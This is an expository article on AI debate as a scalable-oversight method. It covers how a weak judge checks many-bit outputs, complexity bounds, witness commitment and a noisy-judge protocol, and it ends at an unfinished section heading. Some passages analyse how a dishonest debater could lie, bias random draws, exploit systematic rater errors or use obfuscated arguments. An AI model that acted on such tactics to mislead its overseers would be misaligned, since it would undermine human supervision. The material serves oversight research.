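# Checking many-bit outputs in AI debate: one bit per round or continuous reports

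## Debate as a way to check a judged function

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue over a claim, and a judge weaker than either of them decides who won. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty, in the hope that training on many such debates teaches the systems to tell the truth. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems with far less human effort than redoing their work would take.

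Most of the theory concerns claims that are true or false, but much of what people want from an AI system is a grade, a plan or a probability. A *judged function* is a function whose value depends on the judgement of a person or another trusted source, such as the grade an expert panel would give a report. When that value takes many bits to write down, a debate can check it one bit at a time, or it can let a debater state a number and check that the number is close enough. The choice affects how much work the judge does and what a dishonest debater can get away with.

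### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two debaters, here called Alice and Bob. Both see a question and state an answer, and their answers may agree. They take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. In most later versions, Alice makes the claims and Bob challenges them.

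The first example Irving and colleagues give is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, in which each debater has made the strongest move available, and not a full comparison of these or any other destinations. If Alice had opened with a poor destination, Bob could have won by naming a better one, so her best opening is the best destination. This reasoning depends on what they call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

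Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a question too large for it to work through. Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes lie below 2^20, a little over a million. The true count is 82,025, but Alice says 82,030. She must also give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range that add up to her total. Because her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. Bob points to it, Alice splits that half again, and after twenty splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the additions and test whether that number is prime. Doubling the range adds one round. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

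Irving and colleagues connect this to complexity theory by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If it only has to check a solution that someone else supplies, it can handle the larger class NP. Each further turn of argument and reply moves up one level in this hierarchy of classes, and with polynomially many turns debate reaches PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. No real system meets these conditions, and the 2018 paper offers the result as an analogy.

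The paper also reports a small experiment on a question with more than two answers. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The judge compared only the two digits they had named, not all ten. When the liar did not have to commit, and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4%. So two debaters can argue over a question with ten possible answers, provided that they commit first and the judge can tell which of the two answers is better. The second condition is much harder to meet when the answers are grades of 182 and 183 than when they are the digits 4 and 7.

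### Oracles, transcripts and guarantees

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that takes a question, written as a string of bits, and returns one bit, yes or no. The oracle is *stochastic* if the same question can get different answers, as happens when several human raters see the same item. A machine M, which stands for a set of instructions in ordinary language, consults the oracle. One of the paper's examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, drop the ones with clear methodological flaws and run the statistics. The oracle decides whether a particular study has a clear flaw.

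The *transcript* of a computation is the string of bits that M writes. M writes bit t at step t, and the last bit is the answer. For a language model, the transcript is the text it produces in reaching its answer. The transcript of a debate is what Alice and Bob wrote.

The meaning of *query* varies. In the 2023 model, the judge's queries are questions to the oracle, and each one requires human judgement. The debaters also "query" the oracle, but in practice they predict what a person would say, which takes no human time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the bits of the input and the debate transcript that the judge reads. Twenty oracle queries might take an expert all week, whereas a judge can read twenty bits in a moment.

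A protocol, meaning the rules of a debate, comes with two guarantees. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false and Bob plays honestly, Alice wins with probability at most s, whatever she does. The definition requires c to be above one half and s below it. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap between them. With an oracle that always gives the same answer, c can be 1 and s can be 0. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe the same guarantees in game-theoretic terms, where honest play is a dominant strategy, the best choice for each debater whatever the other does.

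A debate is *doubly efficient* when the honest debaters run in polynomial time and the judge does far less work than they do. The judge's running time grows at most linearly with the length of the input and of a single oracle query. The number of oracle queries the judge makes grows more slowly than the input length and is ideally constant. The guarantees hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

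*Cross-examination* lets the debaters and the judge question copies of a debater that cannot communicate with one another. This is easy to arrange with language models by running the same model again with the earlier messages removed from its context. If the copies give conflicting answers, they expose a lie. The judge can also check a single place in a long transcript without reading the rest.

Complexity theory has well-known methods that let a weak verifier check one powerful prover, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems behind them fail when the computation depends on a black-box oracle. Debate avoids this problem by having two provers compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate assumes two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. It offers single-prover checks for two special cases, one where the result survives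 a small fraction of wrong oracle answers and one where the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The objection about equal ability is weaker against doubly efficient debate, where an honest debater with enough computing power to carry out M can beat an opponent of any strength. The objection about truthfulness still applies, because the guarantees only cover debates in which at least one debater plays honestly.

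### Where one bit runs out

In all these models the oracle returns one bit and the question has a yes-or-no answer. Theorists call such a question a *language*, the set of inputs for which the right answer is yes. This was still the case in autumn 2026, both in the protocol of Li and colleagues and in the model that Holland, Zhu and Xue use in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) to study what else a winning debater can communicate. Experiments often use yes-or-no questions too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) concerns whether debate helps a weaker judge decide if a stronger model's answer is correct.

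In practice, evaluators often want more than a pass-or-fail mark. *RMA* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for research mathematics, had three AI judges score each attempted proof from 0 to 10 and averaged the scores, because a pass-or-fail mark could not separate versions of the system that nearly all failed. Evaluators who use scores must also choose a scale. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) had identical responses scored on thirteen numerical scales to measure how much the scale affects an AI judge's marks.

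A judge has to grade a hundred-page report from 0 to 255. There are 256 possible grades, so the output is 8 bits long; a grade of 183 is 10110111 in binary. M is the grading rubric, which breaks the job into hundreds of small questions, such as whether a table supports the sentence under it, and combines the answers into a grade. The oracle answers the small questions. The judged function is the grade M would produce if the oracle answered all of them, but the judge has time for only a few. One debater, Alice, says the grade is 183, and the other, Bob, disagrees.

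The 2018 paper considers long answers, such as a 100-page summary of the effects of quantitative easing, and proposes letting the debaters reveal small parts of the document. This deals with the document's length, but the judge still only chooses between two debaters. The paper also raises the possibility of the judge giving Alice a score anywhere from −1 to 1 and Bob its negative, but notes that it is unclear how to ask people for such scores. Graded scores would change how much a debater wins, but would not by themselves reveal the report's grade.

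Brown-Cohen and colleagues state in a single sentence of their 2023 paper that the yes-or-no theory extends to long answers by classical search-to-decision reductions, which recover a long answer from a series of yes-or-no questions. For an eight-bit grade, the first question could be whether the grade is at least 128. If it is, the second is whether it is at least 192, and if it isn't, the third is whether it is at least 160. Eight such questions determine the grade. This works for a report with one settled grade, but it takes eight debates, and their errors accumulate. If each debate gives the right bit 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all eight bits are right only about 66% of the time, so each debate has to be more reliable than it would for a single yes-or-no question.

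A stochastic oracle causes a worse problem. To decide a yes-or-no question, M must output yes with probability above two thirds when the answer is yes and below one third when the answer is no. Suppose that repeated runs of the rubric grade the report above 128 half the time and below 128 half the time. Then the question "Is the grade at least 128?" has no right answer in the sense the theorems require, even though the report's average grade is well defined.

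### Three things the output might be

Human judgement can be written more generally as a function H: X → ΔY, where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over Y. The stochastic oracle above is the case where Y contains only yes and no. A distribution over yes and no is a single number, the probability of yes, so a theorist working with one bit hardly needs to distinguish the distribution from a number. A distribution over 256 grades has 255 free numbers, so the theorist has to specify what the debate is meant to get right.

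The correct output might be an exact string. If the oracle always gives the same answers and the rubric is mechanical, a grade of 182 is wrong when the correct grade is 183. Contracts and computer programs can also need to be exact, since one misplaced comma can change what a contract's signatories must do.

The output might be a real number, such as the average grade over many runs of the rubric. A claim can then be wrong by a little or a lot. If the average is 183.4, a claim of 183 is nearly right and a claim of 90 is badly wrong.

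It might also be a probability distribution over strings. Suppose half the runs give the report 100 and half give it 200. The average is 150, a grade that no run produced, and it doesn't show that the graders are split. Getting each bit's probability right separately doesn't solve the problem either. In binary, 100 is 01100100 and 200 is 11001000, which differ in four places. Flipping a fair coin for each of those four bits makes sixteen grades equally likely, fourteen of which no run produced. Each bit's probability has to depend on the bits before it.

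### Two designs

In the bit-by-bit design, Alice works through the rubric and writes a transcript that ends with the eight bits of the grade. Each round fixes one bit. Bob can *abort*, or stop the debate at one bit and have the judge check only that bit. If the oracle is reliable, the check shows whether the bit is right, as in the location-checking protocols. If the oracle is noisy, Alice states a probability for the next bit and the two debaters jointly draw the bit at random, as in the 2023 noisy-judge protocol. This design is attractive because the judge faces only narrow questions of the kind existing theorems already cover.

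In the continuous design, a debater states a number, such as an average grade of 183.4 or a 70% chance that the grade is above 128. The judge accepts this *continuous report* if its error is no larger than a set *tolerance*, such as two points on the grade. The judge can find the error by asking the oracle a sample of questions or by sending part of the calculation to another debate. The closest published method is prover-estimator debate, described in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). In that method, Bob assigns probabilities to the smaller claims behind Alice's argument, and Alice tries to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. However, the top-level question is still yes-or-no, and the oracle returns a single bit.

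"Bit-by-bit" and "continuous" describe a design choice and are not established protocol names. *Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists the original debate game, cross-examination, doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate, but nothing under either label. A protocol can also combine the two. The noisy-judge protocol fixes a single bit per round, but Bob disputes, and the judge checks, a probability, which is a real number that passes if it is close enough.

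## The case for one bit at a time when outputs are exact

Some outputs must be exactly right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) cite a misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million. A judge who accepted any text within a few characters of the correct one would have accepted the text with that error.

If M is mechanical and the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, then every bit of the output, and of the work behind it, is either right or wrong, and an honest debater can win every time. The remaining concerns are how much the judge reads and how many questions go to a human expert.

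### Halving the computation

The 2023 paper has two protocols for this setting. One works like the debate about counting primes, except that Bob picks out the faulty half of a computation rather than of a range of numbers. Suppose M runs for T steps and needs S bits of memory. A *configuration* is a snapshot of M partway through its run, with its memory contents, position and state. Alice claims that M, started on the input, ends after T steps with the answer yes. The debate then runs as follows.

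1. Alice writes down the configuration that M reaches after T/2 steps.
2. Bob writes one bit, which tells the judge whether Alice's error lies before or after that midpoint.
3. They repeat this on the half Bob chose, then on half of that, until two configurations one step apart remain.
4. The judge checks that Alice's configurations are well formed and carries out the one remaining step, asking the oracle if the step calls for it.

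If Alice's claim about a stretch of the computation is false, then her claim about at least one of its halves is also false, whichever midpoint she chooses. If both of those claims were true, the start would lead to her end point and her original claim would be true. Bob finds out which half is wrong by running M himself. An honest Alice runs M once and reads off whichever midpoint she needs.

By Theorem 5.1 of the paper, the debaters take O(T log T) time and the judge takes O(S log T) time, with O(1) oracle queries. The O notation omits constant factors, and logarithms are base 2. If the grading rubric takes T = 2^20 steps and keeps S = 10,000 bits of notes, the debate lasts 20 rounds and the judge reads roughly 200,000 bits. The judge puts at most one question to an expert, although running M itself takes hundreds. This greatly reduces the human judgement needed, but the judge still has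 a lot to read if the computation keeps long notes.

Methods with a single prover do worse. The best one that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite needs a judge whose running time grows with S², and it can't handle a black-box oracle. Two provers have the same advantage in *refereed delegation*, where a weak client outsources a computation to both and assumes that one is honest. *Refereed Learning* (2025) describes these protocols as simpler and significantly more efficient than those for one untrusted prover, and mentions a refereed-delegation protocol in commercial use. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) cuts the client's time to O(log S + log T), and in its scheme both provers report the honest result without the client checking anything. That scheme assumes provers who maximise their payoff, net of computing costs, whereas Theorem 5.1 holds whatever the opponent's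 motive.

### Naming one faulty step

The other protocol uses cross-examination to avoid reading configurations. Alice first writes out the whole T-bit transcript. Bob then names one location t where he thinks she went wrong, along with the places in the transcript that M reads when it computes bit t. The judge reads those places, works out what bit t should be and compares it with what Alice wrote. Alice wins if they match, and Bob wins otherwise.

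Suppose Alice's last bit, the answer, is false. Bob runs M, compares its transcript with hers, and names the first place where they differ. Everything Alice wrote before that place is correct, so the judge gets a different result from hers when applying M's rule to those earlier bits. She can't shift the error elsewhere because she has already committed to the rest. If her transcript is entirely correct, every location passes the check and Bob loses wherever he points.

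In the grading example, suppose Alice records in her transcript that the table on page 40 supports the sentence under it, but the expert panel would disagree. Bob points to that entry. The judge asks the panel the question as Alice recorded it, and the panel answers no. Alice loses, and the judge has decided a debate over a hundred-page report by asking one question about a single table.

An ordinary step of M depends on only a few earlier bits, but a step that consults the oracle depends on the whole question, which can be up to l bits long. Each of those bits has an address of about log T bits, so the judge's time is O(l log T), as Theorem 5.3 states, and no longer depends on the size of M's memory. For example, a 2,000-bit question is about 250 characters of text. If M runs for 2^20 steps, the question's addresses take up at most 40,000 bits, and far fewer if the question is stored in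 one unbroken block.

| | Halving | Naming one step |
|---|---|---|
| Alice writes | about log T configurations of S bits each | all T bits of the transcript |
| Honest debaters' time | O(T log T) | O(T log T) |
| Judge's time | O(S log T) | O(l log T) |
| Oracle queries by the judge | O(1) | O(1) |
| Cross-examination | not needed | needed |

### How few bits the judge can read

These bounds leave out constants and count running time, which is a poor measure of a person's effort. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced *Debate Query Complexity*, which counts the bits the judge reads. Take a function f with an n-bit input and a one-bit output. Alice argues that f(x) = 0 and Bob argues that f(x) = 1. Both see x and take turns writing bits to a transcript, whose length isn't counted. The judge reads bits one at a time from the input and the transcript, and can choose each one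 based on the bits already read. The Debate Query Complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the judge needs to read for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict on every input, whatever the opponent does.

Their upper bound takes the idea of naming one step and applies it to a *circuit*, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then either accepts her work or writes the number of one gate. The judge reads that number, which takes log s bits if the circuit has s gates, and then reads Alice's value for that gate and for its two inputs. That makes

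DQC(f) ≤ log s + 3.

Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if he has pointed to the final gate and Alice gave it the value 1. Otherwise Alice wins. If f(x) is 0, an honest Alice computes every gate correctly and the final value is 0, so Bob loses whichever gate he points to. If f(x) is 1, Alice has either given the final gate a 1 or given some gate a value that doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob can win by pointing to that gate. For a circuit of a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits from Bob and 3 from Alice.

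Very shallow circuits allow a different debate, in which nobody writes out the whole computation. Alice says that the final gate, an AND, gives 0, so at least one of its inputs must be 0, and she points to it. If that input comes from an OR gate, Bob points to one of that gate's inputs that he says is 1. They take turns working down the circuit until they reach a bit of x. The judge reads one choice per layer plus that bit, which is practical for ten layers but not for a million.

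If a function depends on all n bits of its input, the judge of a debate about it must read at least about log n bits. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions over all possible runs. If some input bit is never among them, flipping that bit can't change the verdict, even though it changes the correct answer for some input. So 2^ℓ must be at least n. For a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits, and the upper bound is 23 if the circuit has about a million gates.

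Closing the remaining gap would be hard, because even a slightly better lower bound on reads would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. If someone proved that a particular function in NP needs at least log n + 6 reads, the upper bound would imply that its circuit needs at least 8n gates. The best lower bound on gates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues could cite for any such function was about 5n.

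Their main theorem is that the functions a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits of the debate are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the input's length. An ordinary debate whose judge does a long but polynomial computation on the transcript can be converted into one that needs this little reading. After the debate, Alice also writes out the value of every gate in the judge's computation, and Bob names one gate for a new judge to check. If the original computation has a billion gates, the new judge reads 33 bits, 30 to identify the gate and 3 for its two inputs and output.

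Conversely, a polynomial-size lookup table can describe everything a judge who makes O(log n) reads might do, and this table can serve as the hint. The debate can also be short, because the debaters can skip any round that the judge would never read.

Randomness hardly helps this judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a randomised judge who errs at most a third of the time still needs at least log n − 3 reads, or about 17 for a million-bit input. For each input bit, they take two inputs that differ only in that bit and have different right answers. They then build one transcript that fits both, in which Alice plays honestly for one input and Bob plays honestly for the other. The judge can tell the two cases apart only by reading that input bit. With fewer than log n − 3 reads, seven eighths of the input bits are out of the judge's reach, and it can do no better than guess on those pairs,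 so its error rate is at least 7/16.

The argument for log n − 3 is entirely about input bits, so it doesn't conflict with an older result in which the judge reads the input for free. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) showed that such a judge, with O(log n) coin flips, can decide any problem in PSPACE after reading a constant number of bits of the debate. The players have to encode their moves so that a lie shows up almost anywhere the judge looks, which makes the debate longer. *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* (Drucker) later reduced the length to nearly linear in the size of the original judge's circuit. Both constructions use machinery from the PCP theorem, a result about checking proofs by reading a few random bits. That theorem fails in the presence of a black-box oracle,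 so letting Bob point to the error is the safer design for a judge who may have to consult human experts.

Random bits do help a judge with almost no memory. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (Demirci, 2012) shows that a judge with constant memory can check any problem in P if it has a fixed number of random bits, but only the simplest patterns without them. This result doesn't describe a human judge with a notepad, who has more memory.

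### From one output bit to many

All of these theorems concern functions with a single output bit. Extending them to longer outputs takes only a short derivation, given here as a derivation and not as a published theorem. The claim "f(x) = y" is itself a yes-or-no claim about x and y together, even if y is 256 bits long. To check it, take the circuit for f, add one gate per output bit to compare that bit with y, and join the m comparisons with m − 1 further gates. This adds just under 2m gates, so

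DQC("f(x) = y") ≤ log(s + 2m) + 3.

For a circuit of 2^20 gates, a little over a million, with a 256-bit output, the comparison adds 511 gates. This pushes the total just past 2^20, so Bob needs 21 bits to name a gate and the judge reads 24 bits in all. With a separate debate about each output bit, the judge would read 23 bits per debate, or 5,888 in total. That figure assumes every output bit depends on the whole circuit. If the circuit split into 256 independent pieces of 4,096 gates, the judge would read only 15 bits per debate, but the total would still be 3,840.

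The location protocol reduces the need for human judgement by just as much. Alice's transcript ends with 256 output bits instead of one, but Bob still names a single step. The judge therefore asks an expert at most one question, compared with as many as 256 if each bit had a separate debate.

The strongest argument for working in bits is that Bob needs only one error to refute the whole answer. It makes no difference to him or the judge whether Alice got one bit wrong or two hundred, and doubling the length of the output barely makes a dispute harder to settle. No other protocol could do much better. Changing any bit of y makes a true claim false, so the claim depends on all m bits of y as well as on the input. For a function that uses all n bits of its input, the lower bound therefore becomes log(n + m).

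The judge can settle the dispute after reading perhaps one bit of y, or none, but anyone who wants to use all 256 bits has to read all of them. Reading a grade is trivial, but the people who sign a hundred-page contract still have to read a hundred pages.

### When several outputs are valid

So far f has had exactly one right output for each input, but a planning problem seldom has only one right answer. A hospital might need a rota that puts exactly one of two doctors on duty on Saturday. If 1 means on duty and 0 means off, the valid rotas are 10 and 01. Suppose one debate is about whether some valid rota has the first doctor on duty, and another is about whether some valid rota has the second doctor on duty. Both debates correctly end in yes, but the two bits come from different valid rotas. Together they give 11, which puts both doctors on duty and is not valid.

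Settling bits separately is safe if only one answer is possible, so one fix is to rule out all the others first. *Average-Case Complexity* does this with a random hash function, a rule that scrambles each string into another. The procedure keeps only the valid outputs whose scrambled form begins with j zeros. If j is about the logarithm of the number of valid outputs, exactly one survives with constant probability. The right j isn't known in advance, so the procedure tries every value up to m and checks all m bits of the output each time. For 256 bits that is 65,536 yes-or-no questions, and the method that answers them must fail on less than one case in 65,536. *Derandomizing Isolation In Catalytic Logspace* (2025) assigns weights to the possible parts of a solution so that one valid solution is strictly the lightest. Its algorithm can then test every part in parallel, by forbidding that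 part and checking whether the lightest solution gets heavier.

A more direct solution is to choose each bit based on the earlier ones, as the eight questions about the grade did. For the rota, the first question is whether any valid rota begins with 0. One does, so the first bit is 0. The next question is whether any valid rota begins with 00. None does, so the second bit is 1, and the rota is 01. *Efficiently Listing Projected Trees, and Equivalence of Listing and Enumeration* (2026) gives the general form of this search-to-decision reduction. The bits always come from the same valid output because each question includes the bits already fixed.

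The reduction also picks out a particular answer, the one that comes first in dictionary order. *Pseudo-deterministic Proofs* (2017) introduced proofs that a solution is a particular *canonical* answer like this one, so that a dishonest prover can't get the verifier to accept a different valid answer. *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2019) gave versions in which the prover also runs in polynomial time. For example, to find three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero, the prover takes time proportional to n², and the verifier takes roughly n^1.5 to confirm that a triple is the first one.

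Goemans and colleagues observe that this approach needs two kinds of proof. A prover can show that a valid output begins with 0 by producing one. To show that no valid output begins with 0, a single prover needs a special argument that covers every possibility. Debate makes this easier, because Bob can refute a false claim of nonexistence by producing the output that Alice says does not exist. The judge then only has to decide whether that output is valid. But to say honestly that no valid output begins with 0, Alice has to know that this is true, which may take an exhaustive search. Bob may also need an exhaustive search to catch her lying.

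The other fix is for Alice to commit to the complete output before anyone argues over any part of it. Irving and colleagues already had debaters choose their long answers at the start. The witness protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues makes this precise. A *witness* is a proposed solution, such as a plan, and M now checks solutions instead of finding them. Alice writes down the whole witness w, and then she and Bob run the location protocol on M with x and w as the input. If Alice joined the first half of one valid plan to the second half of another, M would reject the combination, and Bob could point to the step where her transcript misreports M's computation.

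As before, the judge in Theorem 7.1 needs O(l log T) time and a constant number of oracle queries. The theorem lists the debaters' time as O(T), but its proof reuses the location protocol, which takes O(T log T). T is now the time needed to check a solution, which for a timetable or a mathematical proof can be far less than the time needed to find one. The debaters' time excludes this search because the theorem assumes the honest debaters are given the witness along with the question. If Alice loses, the judge learns that her plan is invalid, but not whether a valid plan exists.

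For most exact outputs with several right answers, committing first is better. It takes one dispute, while fixing the bits in order takes up to m linked disputes, and nobody has to prove that something doesn't exist. But it gives up control over which valid answer comes out. Two runs can end with different correct plans, and a dishonest Alice can pick the one that suits her. When everyone has to arrive at the same answer, the canonical output is worth the extra work.

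A debate can also combine both. Alice can commit to a complete output and claim that it is valid and that no valid output comes earlier in dictionary order. Bob then attacks either a step in her check or the claim that her output comes first. To attack the second claim, he writes out an earlier output that he says is valid. The judge still deals with one dispute, though the debate is slightly longer. Honest debaters must still find the first valid output, which is harder than finding any valid output and may be infeasible for a long plan.

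### What the bounds assume

The query-complexity results place no limit on the debaters' computing power. This hardly matters for the bound of log s + 3, because honest debaters only need to evaluate the circuit, but it matters a great deal for PSPACE/poly, where they may need to find the best move in a game with exponentially many continuations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a logarithmic amount of reading still suffices when the debaters are limited to polynomial time, and whether debates between actual language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

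The figure of 24 reads comes from a model without a human oracle, in which every step combines two bits. Twenty-four bits hold three characters of text, which is enough to check an AND gate but not to decide whether a study has a methodological flaw. If the disputed step is a matter of judgement, someone has to read the question, so the number of reads for the grading rubric is closer to the location protocol's O(l log T) than to 24.

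Alice's transcript must also be long enough to hold the entire computation. The 2023 theorems apply to work that a person could have checked by reading every step, given enough time, and they reduce that reading to one step. They don't cover conclusions that an AI system reached in a way it can't write out as steps a person could follow. Halving shortens what Alice writes, but both debaters still have to run all T steps. The 2018 proposal allowed exponentially long computations, but with realistic debaters this makes obfuscated arguments possible, in which Bob knows there is an error but can't find it.

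The one-bit method also depends on the oracle giving the same answer each time it is asked the same question. If the expert panel splits evenly over the table on page 40, there is no correct bit at the step Bob names for the judge to compare with Alice's.

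## One bit at a time with a noisy judge

Even when experts disagree about a question, a definite fraction of them would say yes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this fact in their protocol for stochastic oracles, where Alice predicts how likely an expert is to say yes and Bob disputes the prediction. For each query, the oracle picks a person at random and returns that person's answer. Researchers who train language models on human feedback already treat people's ratings similarly, as draws from a probability distribution.

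### Drawing a bit together

Alice claims that M outputs yes with probability at least two thirds. The debate has one round for each of M's T steps, and each round goes as follows.

1. Alice reports the probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits already in the transcript.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a number between 0 and 1, which they are supposed to pick uniformly at random.
3. They add the two numbers and, if the sum is 1 or more, subtract 1. This is addition modulo 1.
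4. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
5. Bob either lets the round stand or aborts.

If Bob aborts, the judge looks only at that step, asks the oracle that step's question many times, and calculates the share of yes answers. Alice wins if her probability is close enough to that share. Otherwise, Bob wins. If Bob never aborts, the last bit of the transcript is the verdict.

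Suppose Alice reports a 0.6 chance that an expert would say the table supports the sentence. She then supplies 0.82 and Bob supplies 0.47. The sum is 1.29, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.29. This is below 0.6, so the bit is 1 and the transcript records that the table supports the sentence. A result of 0.75 would have made the bit 0, which would have been just as correct. The judge therefore checks only Alice's continuous report, not the bit, which is why the protocol is a hybrid of the two designs.

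The debaters have to draw the bit together because Alice could otherwise report accurate probabilities and still choose convenient bits. Suppose twenty questions each split the experts evenly. Alice could truthfully report 0.5 every time and still write yes twenty times in a row, though random draws would produce that result only about once in a million debates.

When the two debaters' numbers are added modulo 1, one honest debater is enough to make the draw fair. Suppose Bob's number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and Alice always supplies 0.9. Adding 0.9 shifts all of Bob's possible numbers by the same distance, and those that pass 1 wrap round to the start, so the result is also equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. This works for any number Alice supplies, as long as she doesn't know Bob's when she picks it. If she knew that Bob had picked 0.47 and she wanted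 a result of 0.1, she would supply 0.63. Cross-examination prevents this, because each number comes from an independent copy of a debater that hasn't seen the other number.

Under the published rules, Alice writes down the bit herself. Bob is supposed to abort if she breaks a rule, but the judge then checks only her probability. If Alice accurately reported 0.6 but wrote 0 when the draw had given 1, she would pass, so the rules have to enforce the draw in some other way. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) does this with a version of the protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In its code, the draw is a fixed part of the protocol and neither debater supplies the randomness.

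In the Lean version, Bob also has to accept or reject Alice's probability before the bit is drawn. In the published rules he sees the bit first, so a dishonest Bob could wait for a bit he doesn't like and then abort. This gains him very little, because the judge's check doesn't depend on the bit, and an honest Alice passes it at least 98% of the time.

### The caffeine review

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a caffeine example, in which a researcher writes a plan, M, for a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. Alice drops studies with clear flaws and keeps only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks. She then pools the results with a random-effects model, which allows for real differences between studies, and looks for the sources of those differences.

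Alice quotes from each study to show why it does or doesn't belong in the analysis. For one study, she reports a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw, and Bob aborts. The judge sends only that question to human raters. If the share who find a flaw is close enough to 3/4, Alice wins. Nobody has to read the other studies or redo the statistics. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* compares this with training a system by having people check all of its predicted answers, which would take far too much human work.

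If Bob doesn't abort, the study drops out of the analysis in about three quarters of debates and stays in for the rest. Two debates over the same literature can therefore pool different studies and reach different conclusions. The same would happen if the researcher asked one randomly chosen person to screen each study.

The protocol handles disagreement among raters but can't correct their errors. Suppose only one rater in ten notices a subtle flaw in a study. The accurate report is 0.1, and the study usually stays in. An honest Alice who knows about the flaw still has to report 0.1, because the oracle's answers define the truth in this model. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such errors as future work, since debaters may exploit questions that people systematically get wrong. They also leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong on a limited set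 of questions.

If the researcher has no plan, Alice can write one with a justification for each step. The debate then follows the witness protocol, now with a noisy judge, and M is instructed to check the plan's justification and then carry out the plan. Theorem 7.2 in the 2023 paper shows that this version has the same guarantees and resource requirements as a debate over a plan supplied in advance. The theorem assumes that either some plan leads M to answer yes more than two thirds of the time, or every plan does so less than one third of the time. It therefore gives no guarantee when the best plan leads M to answer yes half the time.

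### How small errors add up

Alice and Bob have to estimate the oracle's probabilities, so even honest reports are slightly off. Over a long computation, these errors can change the answer. To limit this effect, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require M to be *K-Lipschitz*. This means that if the oracle's probability of answering yes changes by at most ε on every question, M's probability of answering yes changes by at most Kε on every input.

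K never has to be larger than about T. Suppose we run M once with each oracle and use the same random number at each step to sample both answers, as in the debaters' draw. The two runs can first diverge at a given step only if the random number falls between the two oracles' probabilities, which differ by at most ε. The chance that the runs diverge at any point in T steps is therefore at most Tε.

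The protocol is useful when K is much smaller than T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two statistics about a population's answers to a yes-or-no question, the first of which is the mean. A machine that asks n people and outputs one of their answers at random will output yes with probability equal to the mean. If each person's probability of answering yes changes by at most ε, the mean also changes by at most ε, so K is 1.

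The other statistic is the XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of people say yes. Suppose 100 people are all certain to say no, so the XOR is certain to be 0. If each of them instead has a 1% chance of saying yes, the XOR is 1 about 43% of the time. An error of 0.01 in each person's probability therefore changes the probability that the XOR is 1 by about 0.43, so K is at least 43. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it almost meaningless to ask for such a statistic, because one person's mistake can flip it.

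A majority vote falls between the two. If 101 raters are each equally likely to say yes or no, raising every rater's probability of yes by 0.01 raises the chance of a yes majority by about 0.08, so K is about 8. For evenly split raters, K grows with the square root of the number of raters. If each rater instead has a 90% chance of saying yes, the same change has almost no effect on the majority, so K is much smaller. K therefore depends on how much the raters agree as well as on M's instructions.

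The Lipschitz condition allows a small error in the probability of every answer, while one of the single-prover checks in *How to Avoid Debate* requires robustness to a few wrong answers. A rubric whose verdict is one expert's answer to one question has a K of 1, but it isn't robust, because changing that answer flips the verdict.

### The guarantee and its proof

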